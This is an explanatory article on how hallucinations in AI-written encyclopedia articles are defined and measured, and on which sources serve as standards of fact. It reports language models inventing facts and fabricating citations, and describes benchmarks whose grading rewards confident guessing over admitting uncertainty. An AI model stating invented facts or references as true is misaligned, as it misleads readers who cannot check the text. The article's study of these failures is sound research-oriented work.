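# Hallucination in AI-written encyclopedia articles and its measurement against expert-verified sources

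## What counts as a hallucination in an AI-written encyclopedia article

An AI-written encyclopedia article is a reference entry written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million such articles for research. Grokipedia, a public site that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2025, works at a similar scale.

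In the broad sense, a hallucination is generated text that states as fact something false or something its evidence does not support. A wrong birth year is a hallucination, and so is a correct birth year cited to a book that does not contain it. Researchers who count only false statements can get a very different error rate from the same article than researchers who count only unsupported ones.

### What the article promises its reader

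An encyclopedia summarises what people already know about a subject. Its readers mostly know less about that subject than the writer did, so they cannot judge the text just by reading it and need a way to check it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy therefore requires that readers be able to trace everything in an article to a reliable published source. Quotations, and statements that somebody has challenged or probably will, need a citation to a source that "directly supports" them, meaning that the information is explicitly in the source. Editors cannot include a fact that no reliable source has published, even if it is true and they are certain of it.

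The same policy also requires balance, so editors must represent the majority view and any significant minority views in rough proportion to their prominence. Readers also expect an article to cover the main aspects of its subject. A biography of a prime minister that omits her time in office fails them, even if every sentence in it is correct.

An article can look researched when no research went into it. It can have a defining first sentence, dates in brackets, sober section headings and numbered notes. When a person writes an article, those features are at least weak evidence that somebody did some reading, because faking them takes work. A language model produces them as easily as any other text.

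### Galactica

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from 48 million scientific papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) complained in *Galactica* that literature reviews and encyclopedia articles took too much human labour, and proposed that a model could write them automatically. Meta advertised that Galactica could "generate Wiki articles", among other things. It took the demo down after three days, on 17 November, following an outcry over false and sometimes offensive output (VentureBeat, *What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023).

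The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reports that when researchers asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields, it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. An earth scientist interviewed for *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields* (2023) got the answer that Mount Everest consists of igneous rock. Other users found references to papers that did not exist, some attributed to real scientists.

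Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project people mistook for a product, and that it hallucinated less than other models of the time because of its scientific training. That may well be right, but it does not do much to answer the critics, who objected that users gain little from an explanation they need expertise to check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that more training on scientific language can make a model more fluent in that language without making each statement more reliable. Taylor and colleagues had themselves listed verification as future work and called it critical for any production use.

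### Three ways to write an article

Galactica generated text from its weights, the numbers set during training, without retrieving any documents. Saeed and Razniewski chose the same method so that every error in an article could be traced to the model rather than to a retrieved source. In their system, the model proposes section headings for a subject, writes the article under them, and marks links to other subjects, which then get articles of their own. An article written this way is not based on any sources, and the model generates any references it contains.

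Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents before it writes. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) used a typical set-up, in which a search program fetched five 100-word passages for each name from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model then had to write a biography from those passages alone and cite them. A checker can compare the article with the passages, but the model can now also make a new kind of mistake by misreading a passage or adding something to it.

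A deep research agent also does its own searching. It runs a query, reads some of the results, decides what to look up next, and after many such steps writes a long report with citations. Since the agent picks the evidence, an article can be faithful to every page the agent opened and still be wrong because those were the wrong pages. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that even a model connected to a bibliographic database may fabricate or corrupt bibliographic details while it processes the search results.

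### The faults that share the name

Researchers usually judge an article by breaking it into claims, which are single factual assertions that can be checked one at a time. They compare each claim with a reference standard, the source or sources they have decided to trust. A claim is supported if the standard confirms it, refuted if the standard contradicts it, and unverifiable if the standard does not settle it.

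A refuted claim is the clearest case of hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model generating the claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Anyone can check that Jon Fosse won it.

Researchers disagree about whether unverifiable claims count as hallucinations. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model gives a population of two million for Freedonia, the made-up country in a Marx Brothers film. The available documents contain no figure, so the verdict is "unknown", and under their definition an unknown claim is not a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines hallucination as unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", which would include the population figure. The wider definition seems to fit an encyclopedia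 better, because its readers expect claims they can check.

Citations can also be faulty. Sometimes the cited source exists but does not contain the claim, though the claim may still be true. Wikipedia editors mark this with a "failed verification" tag, and students who write Wikipedia articles make the same mistake. A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, often with believable authors, a journal and a DOI (the permanent identifier of a paper). *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) points to generated titles that add words to a real title or contain only part of one. It is hard to say whether such a reference is invented or just badly copied.

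An article can be wrong even when sources support every claim in it. Chiang and Lee asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has articles on two men of that name, a swimmer and an American football coach. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and that he died in 1970, which is true of the coach. A checker who looks at each claim separately finds support for all of them and gives the biography a score of 100%, even though it merges two men into one who never existed.

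Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects, and found that four openly available models tended to blend people with the same name in the biographies they wrote. Human annotators also scored the biographies from two of those models under the requirement that all the facts about one apparent person fit one real person. The scores were 8% to 16% lower under this requirement. The models date from 2023 and are weak by present standards, but Saeed and Razniewski list the same problem among the known limitations of their much newer system, which can merge two subjects with the same bare name into a single entry.

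Omission is a different kind of fault from hallucination. A checker can compare a hallucinated claim with evidence, but can notice a missing fact only by comparing the article with another account of the subject. Avoiding false claims can also lead to more omissions. A model that writes three safe sentences about a chemist will make few false claims but leave out most of her life. Chiang and Lee therefore state that they measure factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, and not recall, how much of the available information the text covers.

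Leaving out a fact is often correct. Wikipedia's verifiability policy does not require editors to include every verifiable fact, and it quotes the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales, who wrote in 2006 that "zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". That preference makes sense for a single doubtful sentence but works less well for a whole article, because a biography can mislead by omitting a fraud conviction even if every claim in it is accurate. Such an omission is a problem of balance, which a count of hallucinations does not measure.

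### One sentence, several verdicts

In a made-up example, an AI-written article includes the sentence "Ilse Varnholt became director of the Karlsund Observatory in 1931" and cites her obituary in a local newspaper. Whether the sentence is a hallucination depends on the facts, the contents of the obituary, and which of the two the checker compares it with.

| What is actually the case | Checked against the world | Checked against the citation |
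|---|---|---|
| She took over in 1931. The obituary mentions the post but no year. | True | Not supported |
| She took over in 1934. The obituary has 1931 by mistake. | False | Supported |
| No record of the year survives. The obituary has none either. | Unverifiable | Not supported |
| She took over in 1931. There is no such obituary. | True | Fabricated citation |
| Her aunt, also Ilse Varnholt, took over in 1931. The obituary is the aunt's. | False of the woman in the article | Supported, if read alone |

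The sentence in the top row correctly states the year Varnholt took over, but the source doesn't give that year. The sentence would satisfy a reader who only wants the date. Researchers who work on automatic summaries would still call it a hallucination, because they judge a statement only against the source document. They call it an "extrinsic" hallucination, meaning that the source neither confirms nor contradicts the statement. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source.

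Definitions of "factual hallucination" also conflict. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, reports the term for content that is correct but can't be inferred from the source, which is the case in the top row. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses it for answers that contradict verified knowledge. The Varnholt sentence is true, so it is a factual hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

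In the second row, the sentence is faithful to its source but false, because the model correctly copied an error from the newspaper's obituary. This happens to human editors as well. Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay on the site's policy, says that incorrect information has appeared on Wikipedia because a reliable source had published it. The model passes if the sentence is checked against the obituary, but fails if it is checked against the observatory's own staff records. Readers end up with the wrong year in both cases, though here they can follow the note and find where the mistake came from.

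Liu and colleagues have a tidy way to describe what changes between these verdicts. Anyone who judges a hallucination has to settle three things, usually without mentioning it:

- the reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the purpose (a document, a database, the real world)
- the view, which is the part of that world the model could see when it wrote
- the conflict policy, which determines which source wins when two disagree

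Given those, each claim is true, false or unknown, and a text hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. In their own test case, the prompt includes the line that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the real world. Similarly, the second row of the table depends on the conflict policy, because the obituary and the staff records disagree and somebody has to rank them. Liu and colleagues admit that such rankings can be subjective, but they ask researchers to write them down.

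Suppose the model had written that Varnholt "probably" became director in 1931, when the true year was 1934. *HalluScore* does not count a cautious answer as a hallucination, but other researchers would count the wrong year despite the "probably".

### What researchers have been measuring

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) shows how common each of these definitions is in an audit of 91 papers on text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these papers, 40% define a hallucination as any factual error, however tentatively the model puts it, 35% as a confident factual error, 21% as output that is unfaithful to a given document, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

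In the observatory example, the true but unsupported sentence counts as a hallucination under about a fifth of the papers' definitions. The faithful but false sentence counts as one under three quarters of them, but that share drops to 40% if the model adds "probably".

Kim and colleagues want the field to define hallucination as confident error, because a flat assertion doesn't warn readers that it may be wrong, as "I'm not sure" does. In their small survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

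They would then divide confident errors by asking the same question again in other words. If some rewording gets the right answer, the model had the knowledge and the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If no rewording helps, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs information from outside.

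The experiments support the concern about mixed measurements. Kim and colleagues put short factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and classified the wrong answers. When the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. They then ran published hallucination detectors on the same questions. The seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty gave their highest average score, 0.61, to the questions on which the model had expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector can therefore appear effective largely by flagging answers in which the model had already said it was unsure.

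It is unclear how far this applies to encyclopedia articles. Rewording "write an article about Ilse Varnholt" can't draw out the correct answer, because there isn't a single correct answer. Articles also have no natural place for "I don't know", so the closest a model can come is to hedge a date or leave it out. The case for treating confident errors as the serious ones is, if anything, stronger here, because the encyclopedic style is confident throughout.

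Most of the disagreement over articles is about claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, rather than about confidence. Saeed and Razniewski checked articles that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had written from memory, on subjects that Wikipedia also covers. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The hallucination rate for these articles is therefore about 1% if only refuted claims count, and about 32% if unsettled claims count too. Each subject's claims were checked only against its own Wikipedia article, so some of the unsettled claims are presumably true facts that Wikipedia's editors left out, though the figures don't show how many.

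## Why language models invent encyclopedic details

A human writer who can't find a chemist's birthday usually leaves it out, but a language model working from memory will often supply one anyway. A widely discussed explanation began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that some invention follows from the way models learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and added an argument about how developers test their models. They published a revised version in *Nature* (2026) as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

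### Facts without a pattern

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. They also rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it often. A minor chemist's birthday is harder to learn, because nothing else about her predicts the date and it may appear only in one obituary.

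Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic facts like 572 < 120523, which anyone can work out from a rule. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Encyclopedias contain many arbitrary facts, such as birth dates, years of appointment and middle names.

The Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, can estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from a model's training data. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and five of them belong to species that she logged only once. The estimated chance that her next bird is a new species is 5 in 100. For a model, the equivalent is the once-seen share, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of times facts of that kind appear.

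### The bound

The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. A base model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because, if scaling a group of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, further training would tend to make that change.

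Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in real text are about people whose birthdays aren't in the model's training data. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of the birthday statements it generates must also be absent from that data. But the training data doesn't distinguish the true statements in this group from the false ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

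In Kalai and Vempala's general form, with high probability:

> hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − two small terms

One small term shrinks as plausible falsehoods outnumber facts, and the other shrinks as the training data grow. The proof treats the training documents as independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and makes four further assumptions:

- each document contains at most one fact of the kind in question
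- the training data contain no errors
- there are many more plausible falsehoods than facts
- after training, all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true

Real training data contain mistakes that a model can repeat, so assuming error-free data is generous. In general, the bound could not be much higher, since Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises every fact it has seen, guesses at random about the rest, and hallucinates no more often than the once-seen share.

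The 2025 version reaches a similar result with a different argument, and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. Any language model can be used to check facts by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as this check misclassifies statements from an even mix of true ones and random false ones. For birthdays missing from the training data, the check can do little better than random guessing, so almost every date the model generates for those people is wrong. Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model learns to generate it about as often as it appears in the training text, whether or not that matches the gaps in what the model has learned.

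### Birthdays worked through

If a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the once-seen share is 20% of statements. Those people make up at least a third of all the people whose birthdays appear, because everyone else's birthday appears at least twice.

In Kalai and colleagues' version for prompts, the small terms are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, they are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a perfectly calibrated base model will therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20%. With only a million examples, the second term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

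The model may well have memorised the 20 million birthdays that appear only once in its training text. Its errors are mostly about people who never appear there, and the share of birthdays that appear once is only an estimate of how often those people come up. That estimate assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. An encyclopedia gives Einstein and a forgotten footballer one article each, so writing one probably requires facts missing from the training text much more often than writing ordinary text does. This is consistent with researchers' finding that fewer claims can be verified when the subject is obscure.

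Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a slope of one half doesn't contradict the bound. Language models trained further on short biographies also hallucinated more when more of the facts appeared only once. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about facts they had seen, and cut hallucination by up to 40%. The exact relationship varied too much between models for the formula to reliably predict a particular model's error rate.

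The bound also fails to explain fabricated citations, one of the most notorious errors in AI-written articles. Authors advertise their work, so a real reference usually appears many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers. The share of references seen only once in training should therefore be low, yet models still invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the neural network, which stores titles less reliably than a database.

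### Exams that reward guessing

Most language models people use have been trained further after the base model, partly to reduce false statements, and this works to a degree. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how benchmarks grade answers. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

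Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests out of ten, which is closer to judging an article than marking answers right or wrong. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user. Under similar grading, a short article that leaves out unknown details could score lower than a full article that invents them.

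Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the grading matters. The last column, calculated from their figures, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

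On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it is wrong more than three times as often.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. They tested this on four leading models from late 2025, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. With a stated one-point penalty, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of three or nine points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

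This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public leaderboards score them. It is also unclear how strongly the habit of guessing carries over to articles, where a model can leave out a birthday without being marked down.

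### Whether it has to happen

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and further training can make a model less calibrated but more truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain.

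Other theorists disagree, for example in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) summarises proofs that no computable model can learn every true function or verify every truth. A model that has to answer every question will get some wrong, but it can avoid this if it is allowed to decline, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. A model that always declined would never be wrong but would be useless, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how many questions a system that may abstain can still guarantee to answer.

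For encyclopedias, the most serious objection to abstaining seems to me to be that it also removes correct information. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, a well-calibrated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers to lower its hallucination rate from 25% to 5%. Its confidence scores roughly matched how often it was wrong, but they didn't reliably identify which answers were wrong. An article edited this way would lose about half of its true details along with most of the false ones.

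The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also questionable. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, describes it as the idea that a model has no reliable signal for separating facts from falsehoods outside its training text. This is nearly right for birthdays but less so for birthplaces, because a person's surname, language and first employer all narrow the choice. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and add that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower for documents that contain several facts, as encyclopedia articles do. But a long article also gives a model many chances to make an error. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 64% of articles with 20 claims will contain at least one falsehood.

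### What search and reasoning change

A model that can search doesn't need to have memorised a chemist's birthday. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since it could check its text against the document and remove the mistakes. Search has almost solved the problem for short questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers about 95% of SimpleQA correctly.

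Long answers on specialised subjects are much harder to get right. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard* from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A second language model then looked up the sources, read them in full where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or didn't contain the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. Newer models have since replaced it, and the test did not include encyclopedia articles. The choice of subject matters a great deal, because Fan and colleagues also report a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family, without browsing, on an older test of long answers about well-documented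 topics.

More searching doesn't guarantee a better result. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), an October test of long web searches, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an answer precision of only 68%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But Google's agent fabricated 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%, so an agent's design probably matters more than the number of steps.

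Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers, reduces hallucination. Fan and colleagues found that it did, but that extra effort didn't reliably reduce hallucination further. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on questions for which no knowledge exists and found that reasoning models hallucinated more than the others, though a larger reasoning budget didn't make this worse. Reasoning may help a model recall what it has learned, but when there are no facts to recall, it only gives the model more room to construct an answer.

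### Errors that retrieval adds

Search engines match names more easily than they identify people. A search for Ilse Varnholt, the made-up observatory director, may return her aunt's obituary, and the article then gives Varnholt a date that a real newspaper printed about her aunt. Chiang and Lee's models mixed up people with the same name in this way, and so did Grokipedia in its biography of the journalist Bill Adair.

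Models may also invent details to fill out an article. A biography conventionally has sections on early life, education, career and legacy, but the pages a model finds may cover only the career. The model can leave the other sections short or fill them with likely details, and a citation to a real page makes these guesses hard to spot. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA in fact requires answers that don't change over time. The researchers also found more hallucinations later in a conversation, as models built on their own earlier mistakes. The same may happen when a model writes an article section by section. The risk of a mismatch between text and source is greater still if the system adds citations after writing the text.

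A model can also copy errors from a poor source. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave five models web search results to help them find and correct hallucinations. The results helped, but how much they helped depended on the quality of the pages and how well the model filtered them. Filtering is hardest for an obscure subject, because there may be no second page to check the first against.

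Old pages cause a similar error, even if they were accurate when written. If a staff page from 2019 lists Varnholt's successor as director, a model that ignores the date will write that he "is" the director. Populations, company owners and record holders go out of date in the same way.

Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding in a source, so they don't count irrelevant search results or stale information. A claim copied accurately from a mistaken or outdated page can pass their check, so the 30% rate for Opus 4.5 with search may leave out many errors that encyclopedia readers would care about.

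## Which sources can serve as the standard of fact

A checker has to compare the article with a better source to catch a mistake that a model copied accurately from a bad page. Researchers usually look for an expert-verified source, meaning one checked by people with relevant knowledge or an editorial role. The term covers very different amounts of checking. A physicist's signed essay on her own field qualifies, and so does a Wikipedia page that one volunteer has read through.

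### Five kinds of standard

Britannica is the traditional choice. Its editors decide what a general reader needs, work with scholars who write or advise on the articles, and investigate errors readers report. Britannica wrote in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), a defence of its accuracy, that it had thousands of contributors and advisers, and that more than 110 Nobel laureates had contributed over the years. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, since they can't see who checked a particular sentence or when.

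The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online work, makes it clearer who is responsible for each entry. A specialist signs it, and members of an editorial board referee it before publication. The editors commission entries on philosophy and closely related subjects, so the encyclopedia is an excellent standard for an article on Kant's ethics but no help in checking one on a minor chemist. Much of an entry is also interpretation, which another specialist might dispute without either being wrong.

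Wikipedia's volunteers write about whatever interests them, as long as reliable publications have covered it. Other volunteers may check the result closely or hardly at all. Researchers who want more assurance can use only Good Articles, which have passed a review by another editor. According to Wikipedia's good articles page, these and the higher-ranked featured articles together make up less than 1% of the encyclopedia.

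A list of vetted websites covers more subjects than Wikipedia does. Saeed and Razniewski, for example, check articles on subjects that Wikipedia lacks against 133 web domains, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They judge each publisher once but don't vet individual pages, so a news agency's hurried first report could be used as evidence.

Researchers can also ask specialists to review an article instead of checking it against a written source. This lets them test any subject for which they can find a willing expert, who may notice misleading emphasis or a missing topic as well as a wrong date. But specialists' time is expensive, and specialists make mistakes too.

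Who counts as a specialist also matters. Thomas Chesney, a lecturer at Nottingham University Business School, asked 69 doctoral students, research fellows and research assistants to assess Wikipedia articles. About half got an article from their own field, and the others got one at random. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *getting beyond accuracy in the wikipedia debate* reports that, surprisingly, those judging their own field gave higher ratings. Non-specialists may therefore distrust correct text as well as miss errors.

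### Wikipedia against Britannica

The best-known test of an encyclopedia by specialists appeared in a news story in the journal *Nature* in December 2005. The journal's news staff wanted to know whether Wikipedia, then almost five years old, was as accurate on science as Britannica.

The staff chose subjects in advance from across the sciences and took the entry on each one from both websites. They sent 50 pairs of entries to specialists without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from. The specialists looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and 42 sent back usable reviews. The staff then dropped some complaints they thought wouldn't matter to an ordinary reader and counted the rest.

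They counted 162 faults in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article, respectively. Only eight, four in each encyclopedia, were serious errors such as misinterpreting an important concept. The worst pair of articles was on Dmitri Mendeleev, co-creator of the periodic table. Michael Gordin, a historian of science who had written a book about him, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article and eight in Britannica's.

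Most of the press took this as good news for Wikipedia, but Michael Twidale, an information scientist, drew a lesson about printed encyclopedias. He told the journal that people had been using them as the gold standard, and it turned out that "we have an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one".

The design was good because reviewers who don't know which text is Wikipedia's can't mark it down for its reputation. However, several of them found the Wikipedia article badly organised, which may have given it away. The count of four errors per article is not a hallucination rate, because it combines omissions with false statements and isn't adjusted for the number of claims in each article.

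### The dispute

In March 2006, Britannica's editors called the research invalid and demanded a full retraction. *Nature* refused on 23 March (Nature, 2006) and later answered the main complaints one by one.

| Britannica's complaint | *Nature*'s reply |
|---|---|
| Some texts came from a yearbook or a students' edition, not from the encyclopedia itself. | The comparison was between websites, and a search of Britannica's site returned those texts. |
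| One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and then complained of omissions. | Staff used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and took care not to count omissions that are normal in a summary. |
| Staff stitched the article on the aldol reaction together from two entries. | This may have confused the reviewer, but two of the four inaccuracies were plain errors of fact. |
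| Nobody checked whether the reviewers were right. | True, but their mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally. |
| The count treated small and large errors alike. | The story reported the eight serious errors separately. |
| A third more errors is not "close". | It is a fair description of four errors against three. |

Some of the disputed points were tiny. One reviewer wanted the Italian town of Crotone spelled "Crotona", but the US Board on Geographic Names agreed with Britannica's spelling. Others were disagreements about what general readers need, such as whether an article on the Haber-Bosch process should include the chemical equation. Even so, as *Nature* pointed out, Britannica contested fewer than half of the 123 faults and corrected many of the others.

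The argument about blind reviewers is convincing for the ranking, but less so for the widely quoted numbers. If reviewers wrongly flagged 50 points in each encyclopedia, the real totals would be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have about 53% more errors instead of 32% more. Mistakes that affect both counts equally don't change the difference between them, but they do change the ratio and both totals. A researcher who wants an error rate for a single AI-written article has no second text to compare it with, so every reviewer mistake directly affects the result.

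A specialist's verdict can be too firm, as the dispute over Mendeleev's birth order shows. The reviewer marked one article wrong for calling him the 14th child, saying he was the 13th. Britannica had called him the 17th, so the article that said 14th was evidently Wikipedia's. Britannica protested that he may have been either the 13th or the 14th. *Nature* replied, correctly, that 17th was wrong either way. But if Britannica was right about the uncertainty, one of Wikipedia's 19 errors may not have been an error, and the reviewer should have marked it "unverifiable".

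*Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) states the result more strongly than the story it cites. It calls the difference "statistically negligible", while the story calls it "not particularly great" and mentions no statistical test.

In a 2012 pilot study, academics compared Wikipedia with other encyclopedias in three languages, according to *Seven years after Nature, pilot study compares Wikipedia favorably to other encyclopedias* (2012), a post on the blog of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. In English, Wikipedia's articles did well against Britannica's on accuracy and references, and the Spanish results were similar. In Arabic, two rival encyclopedias had better style, but accuracy did not differ significantly. The academics considered none of the encyclopedias very suitable for citing in their own publications, which is a reason for caution when a benchmark treats one of them as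 the truth.

### How an article becomes a Good Article

Studies of AI-written articles now often use Wikipedia as the standard of fact, and Good Articles are the part of Wikipedia that has a formal review process. An editor who has done much of the work on an article nominates it. Another volunteer then picks it from the list of nominations, checks that the nominator is a major contributor, and opens a review.

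The reviewer can fail the article immediately if it is a long way from meeting any of the criteria, violates copyright, has clean-up banners that still apply, is the subject of an edit war, or still has problems from an earlier review. Otherwise, the reviewer compares it with the six standards in Wikipedia's good article criteria:

- **Well-written:** the prose is clear and correct, and follows the main style rules.
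- **Verifiable:** the article lists its references, cites reliable sources for anything a reader could reasonably challenge, and contains no original research or plagiarism.
- **Broad:** it covers the main aspects of the subject without going into unnecessary detail.
- **Neutral:** it represents different viewpoints fairly.
- **Stable:** editors aren't fighting over its content.
- **Illustrated:** it has relevant images or other media, if possible, with the right copyright information.

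The nominator usually gets a chance to fix the problems the reviewer finds, and many articles reach the standard during the review. The reviewer then passes or fails the article. Reviewers may suggest other improvements, but can't require anything outside the six criteria.

Wikipedia doesn't require Good Article reviewers to be experts. Its reviewing guide says, "You don't even need to be knowledgeable about the subject." Some reviewers and writers are specialists, but the Good Article badge doesn't show which articles a specialist wrote or reviewed. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of deep research agents, therefore overstates the expertise behind Good Articles when it calls them "expert-level" and credits them with a "meticulous expert review process".

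A careful reviewer with no background in entomology can tell whether an article on parasitic ants is clear, balanced and full of citations, but will probably not notice that it relies on a classification entomologists have abandoned. Wikipedia's six Good Article criteria also don't directly require an article to be true. The page about Good Articles describes their information as "factually accurate and verifiable", but the criteria include only verifiability. Even that is not guaranteed, since the sources Wikipedia cites don't always support the claims they are cited for.

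Nobody seems to have published a study in which specialists check the accuracy of Good Articles. The closest evidence is about featured articles, which have to meet stricter criteria. Bayer and Ross (2010), in *Study of featured article quality, Facebook integrates Wikipedia pages, and more*, report that David Lindsey, a Georgetown University student, asked subject experts to assess 22 of them. Nearly a third failed Wikipedia's criteria for that status. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%, and an article can fail the criteria for reasons other than false statements. Still, Good Articles pass an easier review, so they are unlikely to be much better.

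A review can also fail to notice that an article's subject is invented. El Louadi mentions the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never took place. Its Wikipedia article survived from 2007 to 2012 and passed one of the site's quality reviews. The article presumably had the structure, tone and references that reviewers look for.

Even so, Good Articles are not a bad choice. They are longer and better sourced than most of Wikipedia, and because they are required to be broad, they are a reasonable guide to what an article should cover. They are less suited to settling whether a disputed detail is true, so "carefully edited" describes them better than "expert-level".

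### Where Wikipedia contradicts itself

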